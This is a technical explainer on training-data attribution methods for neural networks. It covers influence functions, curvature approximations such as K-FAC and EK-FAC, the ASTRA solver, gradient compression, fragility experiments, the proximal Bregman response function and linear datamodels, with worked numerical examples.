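The left-hand term comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and the sum on the right comes from the curvature of the network. The Gauss–Newton matrix G is the average of the left-hand term over the training set. Averaging instead of summing multiplies every influence score by n, which doesn't change their ranking. For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, even where the Hessian does. For example, suppose a network has one parameter θ, output θ², target 4 and loss ½(θ² − 4)². At θ = 1, the left-hand term is 4 and the right-hand term is −6, so the Hessian is −2 but the Gauss–Newton value is 4.

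Dropping the right-hand term treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values. G can still have zero eigenvalues, so researchers add damping and invert G + λI. This divides the component of ∇φ in a direction of curvature σ by σ + λ instead of σ. With λ = 0.01, damping shrinks the result by about 1% in a direction of curvature 1, but to about a hundredth of its undamped size in a direction of curvature 0.0001. The damped estimate approximates the effect of a smaller adjustment near the trained parameters instead of full retraining.

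Stopping LiSSA early in effect increases the damping beyond the chosen λ. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that cutting the series off after J terms is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. In the example with curvatures 1 and 0.001, stopping after 100 terms adds 0.01, ten times the curvature of the flat direction.

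### Kronecker factors

Iterative methods start from scratch for each query. The alternative is to approximate G once, in a form that is easy to invert. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse developed in 2015 to speed up training, does this layer by layer.

Consider a layer that multiplies M inputs by a matrix of weights to produce P outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight from input i to output k is aᵢsₖ, where aᵢ is the value of the input and sₖ is the derivative with respect to the output. For the usual classification losses, G is the average product of such gradients, provided that the labels are random draws from the model's own predictions instead of the true labels. The curvature entry for two weights, one from input i to output k and the other from input j to output l, is therefore the average of aᵢaⱼsₖsₗ. K-FAC replaces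 this with the average of aᵢaⱼ times the average of sₖsₗ. The layer's whole curvature block then comes from an M × M matrix A and a P × P matrix S, through an operation called the Kronecker product:

G for the layer ≈ A ⊗ S

The approximation assumes that the inputs are independent of the output derivatives. It also sets the curvature between different layers to zero. In return, inversion becomes easy, because the inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If V is the layer's part of ∇φ, arranged as a P × M matrix, the product with the inverse is S⁻¹VA⁻¹. The saving is modest for a tiny layer and enormous for a realistic one:

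| | 3 inputs, 2 outputs | 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 | 1 million |
| Entries in the full curvature block | 36 | 10¹² |
| Entries in A and S | 13 | 2 million |
| Entries that EK-FAC stores | 19 | 3 million |
| Operations to invert the full block | about 200 | about 10¹⁸ |
| Operations to invert A and S | about 35 | about 2 × 10⁹ |

K-FAC's independence assumption can make the scale of its curvature estimate badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with input a and output derivative s. On half the examples a is 2 and s is 0, and on the other half a is 1 and s is 2. K-FAC multiplies the average of a², which is 2.5, by the average of s², which is 2, and estimates the curvature as 5. The correct value is the average of a²s², which is 2.

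EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC), which Thomas George and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each of them:

1. Run the model on training data and estimate A and S.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of both matrices. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives MP directions in the space of weights.
3. Go through the data again and average the squared component of the gradient along each direction. These averages are the corrected eigenvalues.
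4. For each query, express ∇φ in these directions, divide each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and convert back.

In the layer with 3 inputs and 2 outputs, K-FAC derives six eigenvalues by multiplying each of three numbers by each of two others, while EK-FAC measures all six separately. In the layer with a single weight, EK-FAC gets the correct value of 2. Only the last step depends on the query, and it takes a few matrix multiplications.

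Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used EK-FAC to compute influence for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier influence work were image models with 300 million parameters. In a language model, a sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), and K-FAC doesn't fully describe how the terms in that sum are correlated. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, then used the complete summed gradients in step 3 so that at least the eigenvalues were right on average. They held the attention layers fixed and computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain most of the parameters.

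In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and computed inverse-Hessian-vector products orders of magnitude faster. They measured accuracy against a damped, local target, not against retraining. EK-FAC also needs extra memory. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, it stores M/P + P/M + 1 extra numbers per weight, which is 3 for a square layer and 5.25 for one with four times as many outputs as inputs. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues had to split the curvature within each layer into smaller blocks.

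### Correcting the EK-FAC answer

More computation makes LiSSA more accurate, but EK-FAC's assumptions put a floor under its error. Wang and colleagues combine the two in an algorithm called ASTRA. It keeps a running estimate u of the answer and updates it by

u ← u − α(Ĝ + λI)⁻¹[(G̃ + λI)u − ∇φ]

where Ĝ is the EK-FAC approximation and G̃ is an estimate of G from a random batch. The bracket measures how far u is from solving the equation, and it is zero on average when u is right. If u starts at zero and α = 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps remove the error that EK-FAC's assumptions introduced.

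This works quickly because EK-FAC has already corrected most of the difference in scale between steep and flat directions. If EK-FAC estimates the curvature of 0.001 in the earlier example as 0.00125, then without damping or noise the first step reaches 80 per cent of the correct value, and each further step removes 80 per cent of the remaining error. Three steps are enough to pass 99 per cent, whereas plain LiSSA needed about 4,600. In practice, noise in the batches makes smaller steps necessary, and Wang and colleagues ran 200 or 300 for each query. They also found ASTRA easier to tune, as one learning rate worked best on all four tasks in their comparison, while the best rate for the plain series varied by a factor of 100.

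Experiments on ASTRA's effect on attribution covered seven settings, none with more than 6,144 training examples. Five used small fully connected networks. The other two used ResNet-9, a convolutional network for images, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Each setting involved retraining on 100 random halves of the data, 10 to 100 times per half. With ASTRA, influence functions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when the scores were averaged over several separately trained models. ASTRA beat EK-FAC at the same damping in almost every setting.

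The largest gain was for ResNet-9, trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, where ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. Some of that gap may come from the averaging. But a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, and K-FAC needs two extra assumptions to handle this, so ASTRA had more error to correct.

Most of the benefit seems to come from low-curvature directions. Wang and colleagues lowered the damping to 0.0001 on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and projected the solution onto directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.00001. Keeping only the directions with the highest curvature lowered the LDS considerably. The score also kept rising as the solver ran, even after the high-curvature directions had converged.

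The extra computation per query is small only if the training set is large. For GPT-2, 300 steps with batches of 16 process 4,800 sequences, slightly more than the 4,656 in the training set. For the digits, 200 steps with batches of 256 process more than eight times the training set. A few hundred steps might also be enough for a model trained on billions of sequences, which would make the added work negligible next to computing the training gradients, but Wang and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-2.

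### The gradients of the training examples

Searching the whole training set requires a gradient for every sequence. Grosse and colleagues point out that for a language model this costs as much as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars in 2023, and that each new query would cost the same again unless queries shared some of the computation. The researchers tried two ways to reduce the cost.

One method filtered the training data first. It ranked sequences by TF-IDF, a classic search score that rewards documents for sharing rare words with the query, and computed influence only for the top 10,000. This takes little compute, but it excludes sequences that resemble the query in meaning and use different words, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to find. It also makes queries hard to compare, because each has a different set of candidates.

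Grosse and colleagues also processed many queries together. A training gradient doesn't depend on the query, so a single pass over the data can serve hundreds of queries if all their vectors H⁻¹∇φ fit in memory. Uncompressed, each vector has an entry for every weight in the layers studied. To save memory, they replaced each layer's part of the vector, a P × M matrix, with the product of a P × 32 matrix and a 32 × M matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a million numbers to 64,000, and the reduction factor is greater for larger layers. On the model with 52 billion parameters, the compression had a negligible effect on the scores. Even then, they had only enough compute to search a fraction of the pretraining data.

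### Compressing the gradients

Batching helps only if all the queries are ready at the start. Answering later queries without another pass over the training data requires storing the training gradients on disk. This is practical if the gradients are compressed, but Grosse and colleagues found that full-size gradients took longer to load than to recompute.

A random projection multiplies a gradient g by a k × p matrix R of independent random entries with mean zero and variance 1/k. For two gradients g and h, the inner product of Rg and Rh equals that of g and h on average, with a typical error of about 1/√k times the product of their lengths. With k = 1,024, the error is about 3 per cent of that product. This is small relative to the true inner product when the gradients point in the same direction, but it can be much larger than the true value when they are nearly perpendicular, as the gradients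 of a query and a training example presumably are in most cases.

For a billion parameters, the random projection matrix R would be far too large, so implementations project each layer's gradient separately and from both sides. Multiplying a P × M gradient by a 32 × P random matrix on the left and an M × 32 one on the right leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers, almost a thousandfold reduction for a layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs. For a model with a billion parameters in a thousand such layers, the projected gradients would take up about 4 megabytes per training example instead of 4 gigabytes, so a million examples would fit in about 4 terabytes.

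Compressing the gradients by random projection also shrinks the curvature matrix. With 1,024 numbers per layer, each layer's block has about a million entries, and a computer can invert it directly without K-FAC's assumptions. TrackStar, which Tyler Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this approach. It estimates the curvature from products of compressed gradients, using both training examples and queries, and rescales the gradients with statistics that the optimiser keeps during training. It also scales every gradient to unit length so that a few examples with huge gradients don't rank at the top for every query. This makes the scores better suited to ranking examples than to predicting the size of the effect of removing them. TRAK, which Park and colleagues designed as a substitute for datamodels that needs less computation, also relies on random projection.

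LoGra, another method from 2024, can choose its projection from the data by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which gradients vary most. These tend to be the steep directions, but H⁻¹ gives most weight to the flat ones. Wang and colleagues' experiment that kept only steep directions suggests that such a projection could discard useful information, though they did not test LoGra.

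Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, partly measure how much accuracy is lost when gradients are compressed. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the LDS on 50 queries with 400 retrained models. EK-FAC with uncompressed gradients scored 0.257, and TrackStar with gradients compressed to 1,024 numbers per layer scored 0.184. The methods also differ in how they estimate curvature and scale gradients, so compression may account for only part of the gap. The EK-FAC score is not directly comparable with those from Wang and colleagues, who used different models, queries and training settings.

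### What current tools can run

Bergson, an open-source library from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, has two main workflows. Users who expect many queries can store compressed training gradients on disk and search them like any vector database. Users with a fixed set of queries can score each training example against them in one pass over the data and save only the scores. This needs little storage and no compression, but any new query requires another full pass. Bergson can also compute influence through LoRA adapters, small trainable add-ons that some people fine-tune instead of the full weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-32 adapter has 64,000 parameters instead of a million.

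Quirke and colleagues measured the largest model that each method could handle on one machine with eight A100 processors. The limit with EK-FAC was 14 billion parameters, both for Bergson and for an older library called Kronfluence. Bergson reached 72 billion when it used plain inner products of gradients, without curvature. The extra numbers that EK-FAC stores for each weight probably explain much of the difference. Adding machines is straightforward because separate groups of processors can work through different parts of the data without communicating.

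The pass over the data still takes so much compute that researchers take shortcuts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and used Bergson to look for the sentences responsible for particular grammatical patterns and facts. Scoring the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored a sample of 5 million sentences, plus the sentences relevant to each fact. They also fitted K-FAC to compressed gradients and left out the eigenvalue correction, which takes another pass over the data and brought no clear improvement in their tests. But Wang and colleagues describe the correction as a material improvement. Both may be right, since Sindlinger and colleagues used compressed gradients and judged the scores by whether they identified sentences with a known property, not by retraining on random subsets.

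## Do influence estimates match what retraining shows in deep networks?

Influence estimates often don't match the results of retraining in deep networks. For logistic regression, influence functions rank training examples in nearly the same order as retraining does. For deep networks, the correlation between estimated and measured effects has ranged in experiments from about 0.9 to zero, depending on the architecture, the query and the training settings. Researchers still disagree about how much of the mismatch comes from errors in the estimates and how much comes from the retraining experiments used to check them.

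### Assumptions that deep networks break

The influence formula requires parameters that uniquely minimise the training loss. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose a model has two parameters that both start at 0, and two training examples, A with loss ½(θ₁ − 1)² and B with loss ½(θ₂ − 1)². Training on both examples leads to (1, 1). Training on A alone leads to (1, 0), because A's loss doesn't depend on θ₂, so removing B changes θ₂ by −1.

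The influence estimate of this change is zero because the model fits B perfectly, so B's gradient is zero. The leverage correction doesn't help, since B's leverage is 1 and the corrected estimate is 0/0. Long enough training brings θ₂ to 1 for any positive weight on B but leaves it at 0 when the weight is zero, and a derivative taken at full weight doesn't capture that jump.

Models with many minima also have flat directions, in which the parameters can move without changing the training loss. The Hessian is then singular, so it has no inverse. If the loss curves downward in some direction, the Hessian is indefinite. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the classical formula is undefined under these conditions.

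Damping makes the calculation possible, but the scores may still depend heavily on directions that the data barely constrain. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, looked at the features that ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes for CIFAR-10 photographs. The variance of these features was over 100,000 times as large in some directions as in others, and attribution scores divide by that variance. With the ordinary measure of distance, they couldn't guarantee the order of a single pair of training examples under small changes to the data. When they measured distance relative to the features' own variance, they could guarantee 68.7 per cent of pairs. (A missing guarantee isn't an observed reversal, since it covers the worst possible change.)

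Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so the gradient isn't zero and further training would change the model even with no data removed. Random starting parameters and batch order also make each retrained model different.

### The fragility experiments

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tests how much these violations matter by comparing influence estimates with retraining on networks of increasing size. The first network, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, had one hidden layer of five units, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.51 even with damping.

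Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Using LiSSA instead of the exact inverse made only a slight difference, so the solver wasn't the main problem on this dataset.

They then tested larger image classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss, with the networks roughly in order of depth:

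| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlations fall with depth on both datasets. But weight decay doesn't reliably raise them, since three of the networks had higher correlations on CIFAR-10 without it. Each correlation also comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it. With 40 images, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.16, so many of the smaller correlations could be due to chance. The correlations were usually even lower for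 a test image with median loss.

The small network in the top row is the kind that Koh and Liang tested on only the most influential images. When Basu and colleagues instead chose training images at the 30th percentile of estimated influence, the correlation dropped sharply, so the good result doesn't extend to the rest of the ranking. (Those images presumably also have smaller true effects, which are harder to measure.)

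The largest test used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. For two test images, Basu and colleagues removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn and continued training for two epochs, or passes over the data. The correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15. Then they ran two more epochs with all the images present, and the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. The effect of extra training could therefore be much larger than the effect of removing one photograph. Basu and colleagues noted this problem and suggested removing groups of images instead.

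Their preliminary group tests also found weak correlations for ResNet-18, between 0.01 and 0.21 on the digits and between 0.01 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Noise is less likely to explain these results because removing a group has a larger effect, but a larger change also makes the straight-line extrapolation less accurate.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts. They began with retraining from scratch without the example, and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate:

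| Change to the procedure | Resulting difference |
|---|---|
| Start from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones | Warm-start gap |
| Penalise moving away from the trained parameters, as damping does | Proximity gap |
| Replace the training loss with a penalty on changed predictions | Non-convergence gap |
| Replace the network's outputs and the loss with local approximations | Linearisation error |
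| Solve for the answer with LiSSA instead of exactly | Solver error |

They call the top three "gaps" because each comes from asking a different question. The other two are errors in answering it.

In the model with examples A and B, the warm-start gap is the only reason the influence estimate differs from retraining. Continuing from (1, 1) without B leaves the parameters unchanged, which matches the influence estimate of zero, but retraining from (0, 0) without B gives (1, 0).

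The non-convergence gap can arise even in a model with a single minimum. Take the earlier regression through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and suppose training stops at a slope of 1.5, short of the best slope of 1.643. If we remove (1, 1) and train to convergence, the slope rises by 0.192. Training to convergence with all three points would have raised it by 0.143, so only 0.049 of the rise is due to the removal. The influence estimate at the stopping point is 0.5/14 = 0.036, which is fairly close to 0.049 but far from 0.192.

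Bae and colleagues measured the five parts by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, from each of several models. They compared the models' outputs on the training data after each change of procedure. For two regression datasets, one on the strength of concrete and one on the energy use of buildings, the average differences in the outputs of a network with two hidden layers were:

| Part of the mismatch | Concrete | Energy |
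|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | 0.079 | 0.016 |
| Proximity gap | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Non-convergence gap | 0.082 | 0.016 |
| Linearisation error | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Solver error | 0.017 | 0.000 |

The targets have a standard deviation of 1, so the larger gaps on the concrete data are about 8 per cent of a standard deviation. The warm-start and non-convergence gaps account for most of the mismatch. The proximity gap is tiny here, and on the concrete data it is smaller than the solver error.

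Bae and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion for convolutional networks, an autoencoder and a small transformer language model, where the three gaps together were larger than the two errors. For the language model, which had trained for only ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the five parts. All five were small for penalised logistic regression.

They also varied the training settings for a network trained on handwritten digits. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and more weight decay reduced the overall mismatch. More damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error. Depth had no strong effect on any part of the mismatch, unlike in Basu and colleagues' experiments.

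### The proximal Bregman response function

After the first three changes, the procedure still involves training a network, but with a different objective. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the trained parameters, whether or not they have converged, and let zⱼ(θ) be the network's outputs on example j. When the removed example is i, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

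(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(zⱼ(θ), zⱼ(θˢ)) − (1/n) ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The sum penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training set. D is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds its tangent at the old one:

D(z, zˢ) = ℓ(z) − ℓ(zˢ) − ∇ℓ(zˢ)ᵀ(z − zˢ)

For the squared error ½(z − t)², the target t cancels and D is ½(z − zˢ)², so the model's own predictions in effect replace the labels. Fitting the original labels better therefore brings no gain, which removes the effect of unfinished training. The loss must be convex in the network's outputs to keep D from being negative. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, even when they aren't convex in the parameters.

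The term −(1/n)ℓᵢ(θ) falls as the loss on example i rises, so minimizing it undoes that example's pull on the parameters. The final term, the damping, keeps the parameters close to θˢ. Without the −(1/n)ℓᵢ(θ) term, θˢ would be the minimum, since both penalties are zero there. This gives the PBRF a proper starting point even if training stopped early.

For a small change, the gradient of the average divergence is approximately G(θ − θˢ), where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero gives

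G(θ − θˢ) − (1/n)∇ℓᵢ(θˢ) + λ(θ − θˢ) = 0

and therefore θ − θˢ = (1/n)(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θˢ). This is the damped influence formula that people already use for neural networks. What had looked like a series of makeshift repairs to the leave-one-out formula is the correct first-order answer for the PBRF. In the unfinished regression, the undamped PBRF changes the slope by 0.038, close to the influence estimate of 0.036.

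Bae and colleagues tested the agreement in networks trained on a tenth of the handwritten digits. They measured how well influence estimates ranked the effects of random removals on test loss. The Spearman correlations with three different references were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
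| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals per network, correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction could be chance, but the PBRF's advantage is far too large to be. Both kinds of retraining look worse here than in the experiments of Basu and colleagues, perhaps partly because these removals were random, while Basu and colleagues chose examples with high estimated influence.

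The PBRF has since become a common way to justify influence functions for neural networks. Grosse and colleagues adopt it for language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original method. However, some agreement between influence estimates and the PBRF is expected, because the influence formula is a linear approximation to the PBRF. High correlations show that this approximation and the solver are good, but not that the PBRF predicts the behaviour of a retrained model.

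### When is the local answer enough?

Influence functions therefore estimate how a trained model would change if we removed one example's effect while keeping the model's parameters and other predictions roughly fixed. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many applications, including finding influential or mislabelled examples and designing data-poisoning attacks. Someone looking for bad labels needs a ranking that puts suspicious examples near the top, and can check those examples by reading them.

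Someone who wants to know what a new model would do without certain data needs an estimate of retraining from scratch, which the PBRF does not provide. In the model with examples A and B, the PBRF for removing B shows no change, even though θ₂ is 1 only because of B. Something similar can happen when a network has memorised a training example. Its loss on the example is close to zero, so the gradient is too, and influence functions may give the example a low score even if the network would fail on it without having seen it.

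The PBRF is one of many possible references. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score has no definite meaning until we specify the behaviour to measure, the intervention on the data, and the training process that follows. They call a change in any of these a specification mismatch, to distinguish it from errors in estimating a fixed quantity.

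They varied these choices for a penalised logistic regression on 20,000 small pictures of clothing. This model has a unique minimum, so non-convexity can't explain any disagreement. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training examples and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

| What changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
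|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and correct-class margin | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss and correct-class score | 0.41 |
| Intervention | Removing an example and adding 10⁻⁵ to its weight | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Removing an example and adding 0.1 to its weight | 0.77 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five | 0.96 |
| Training process | One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.04 |

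The weights in the table are relative to the average training loss, where removing one of 20,000 examples is a change of only 0.00005. Even so, replacing the loss with the correct-class score reverses the order of about 30 per cent of the pairs (τ = 0.41). The rankings from a single gradient step and from re-optimisation are almost unrelated, so neither method is a fair test of the other.

For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found similar results for behaviour and training process. But the agreement between removing examples and increasing their weights was close to zero, with τ between −0.05 and 0.06. The signs of the effects agreed for only 5 to 11 per cent of the examples, whereas chance would give about half. This is probably because the extra optimisation moved a query's loss in the same direction whether an example lost or gained weight. If so, the result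 reflects the non-convergence gap more than any real difference between the two interventions.

The choice of behaviour also matters for practical tasks such as finding mislabelled data. Li and colleagues gave 20 per cent of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and measured how well different attribution methods found them, using average precision, which would be about 0.2 for a random ranking. With loss as the behaviour, LiSSA scored 0.54 and TracIn, which sums gradient inner products over checkpoints saved during training, scored 0.35. With the correct-class score as the behaviour, TracIn scored 0.60 and LiSSA 0.42, so a benchmark that used only one behaviour would have missed the reversal.

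### Is leave-one-out retraining a good reference?

So far retraining has served as the truth, but a retrained model also contains noise. Suppose the true effects of different removals have standard deviation s, and each measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation v. Averaging R runs per removal reduces the noise variance to v²/R. Even perfect estimates would then have an expected correlation with the measurements of only about

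s / √(s² + v²/R)

For example, take a training set of 5,000 examples whose effects on a query vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, in units where the noise of one run is 1. For single removals, s is 0.01. For random halves of the data, as in the LDS, the effects add up. Their sum has variance ¼ × 5,000 × 0.01² = 0.125, so s is 0.35. The highest correlation that a perfect method could expect is then:

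| Runs averaged per dataset | Single removals | Random halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

These effect sizes are invented, but they show how even a perfect method can produce a correlation near zero. Nguyen and colleagues retrained models repeatedly and found few consistent effects of single examples. They recommend treating attribution scores as random variables and trusting them only where the effect persists across initialisations and batch orders.

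Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated earlier tests on models that satisfy the convexity assumption and then on deeper ones. They concluded that the validation procedures may cause some of the apparent fragility of influence estimates. Noise in validation can make correct estimates look wrong, but this doesn't show that any particular estimate is correct.

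Mlodozeniec and colleagues account for the noise in retraining by estimating how removing data changes the whole distribution of a model's outputs. Suppose the loss on a query averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a training example leaves the average unchanged but raises the standard deviation to 0.5. If the losses are normally distributed, the chance of a loss above 1.5 rises from almost zero to 16 per cent. A score based on the distance between the two distributions would reflect this change.

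They also show that influence functions arise in this setting as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming convexity. This justifies the formula without requiring a unique minimum. Estimating a change in the spread by retraining still takes many runs, so the new target doesn't reduce the compute needed for validation.

### How reliable is the LDS?

As the table of runs above shows, the LDS can depend as much on the number of runs per subset as on the attribution method. One can estimate the ceiling on the LDS by training two models with different seeds on every subset and correlating their outputs. If that correlation is r, a perfect method tested against single runs would have an expected LDS of about √r. In the invented case, r is 0.11 and the ceiling is 0.33.

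Using a limited number of subsets adds a separate error. With 100 subsets, the LDS for one query has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true correlation is near zero, and about 0.08 when it is 0.5. Averaging over queries reduces this error less than it would if the errors were independent, because every query uses the same retrained models and one unusual model can affect all the scores. Comparisons between methods are more reliable, since the methods share part of the error.

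Evaluations that average many runs, like those by Wang and colleagues, usually have to use small datasets. In these datasets, each example matters more, but the retrained models may also vary more from seed to seed, so a low LDS from single runs is hard to interpret.

A more accurate solver improved Wang and colleagues' results, largely in directions of low curvature, which suggests that solver error explains more of the mismatch with retraining than Bae and colleagues concluded. Bae and colleagues measured solver error by the change in outputs on the training data. Those outputs barely change in low-curvature directions, so the test may have missed an error that matters for other queries. With the better solver and enough retraining, influence functions did much better on small networks than the leave-one-out correlations would suggest, but they were still much less accurate than for logistic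 regression.

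## What is a datamodel, and how well does it predict?

A datamodel predicts a trained model's output on one query from a list of which training examples were present. It uses no gradients or Hessian, so it works whether or not training reaches a minimum. Ilyas and colleagues treat training as a black box and fit a simple function to its results, much as engineers fit a fast formula to the outputs of a slow simulation.

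### The fitting procedure

Let w be the vector of data weights from earlier, with each wᵢ now either 1 (example i is in the subset) or 0 (it isn't). A linear datamodel is

g(w) = τ₀ + τ₁w₁ + … + τₙwₙ

where τ₀ is a constant and the other τᵢ are the attribution scores. The content of the examples doesn't enter the formula, only their presence. To fit the scores for one query:

1. Draw a random subset that contains a fraction α of the training set, say half.
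2. Train a network on that subset from scratch.
3. Record the network's correct-class margin on the query.
4. Repeat for m subsets. With yⱼ as the margin for subset j, choose the τ values that minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ (g(w⁽ʲ⁾) − yⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |τᵢ|

The left-hand term is ordinary least squares. The right-hand term is an ℓ1 penalty on the absolute size of every score except τ₀, and the combination is called LASSO. Ilyas and colleagues add the penalty because they expect most training images to be irrelevant to a given query. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) derives the penalty's effect when each example enters the subset independently and the number of subsets is unlimited. The penalty moves every score towards zero by the same amount, and any score smaller than that amount becomes exactly zero. For α = 0.5 the amount is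 2λ, so with λ = 0.01 a score of 0.05 becomes 0.03 and a score of 0.015 becomes 0.

Without the penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks made worse predictions for new subsets than penalised ones fitted to 10,000. Ilyas and colleagues choose λ separately for each query, using networks held out of the fit.

As with the LDS, the same networks can be used for any number of queries, so one pool yields a datamodel for every test image. A training image can also be a query, but then the regression uses only the subsets that don't contain it.

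### Why margins?

Whether each network classifies the query correctly is a poor target for a datamodel. For more than 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, the networks were all right or all wrong, which leaves no variation to fit. Correctness also doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a confident error, and least squares isn't designed for outcomes that are only 0 or 1.

Least squares works best when the noise is normally distributed. To compare possible outputs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on the same subset and tested, for each test image, whether the 200 outputs looked normal. Correctness, the probability of the correct class, and the loss failed this test for almost every image, while margins passed, with p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

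They describe this test as a heuristic, but choosing margins over correctness did improve predictions. Using 100,000 networks, they scored each training image by the average output of the networks that had seen it minus the average output of those that hadn't. They then used these scores to compare networks that got the query right with networks that got it wrong. The prediction was higher for the network that got it right 56 per cent of the time with scores computed from correctness, and 65 per cent of the time with scores computed from margins. LASSO on margins raised this to 72 per cent. Margins are therefore better to record even when only correctness matters.

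### Four training images

Suppose the query is a photograph of a plane and the training set has four images. A and B are near-identical planes, C is a bird that looks like a plane, and D is a frog. Training gives a margin of 4 if A or B is present (or both), C lowers the margin by 2, and D does nothing. With α = 0.5, there are six possible subsets. An unpenalised fit gives A and B a score of 2 each, C a score of −2, D a score of 0, and a constant of 1.33:

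| Subset | Margin after training | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 5.33 |
| A, C | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, C | 2 | 1.33 |
| A, D | 4 | 3.33 |
| B, D | 4 | 3.33 |
| C, D | −2 | −0.67 |

The fit isn't perfect, because no sum of fixed scores can express "A or B", but it captures about 80 per cent of the variance. It also correctly predicts the effect of removing A and B together, which leave-one-out effects miss. On the full set of four, the margin is 2. Removing either A or B alone leaves it at 2, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Removing both lowers the margin to −2, a group effect of 4, which equals the sum of their datamodel scores.

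The score of 2 is an average of two effects, since adding A raises the margin by 4 if B is missing and changes nothing if B is present. Saunshi and colleagues prove in general that, when each training example is included independently, the best linear score for an example is its average effect over random choices of the other examples. *DsDm* (2024) notes that regression finds these scores if it has enough subsets.

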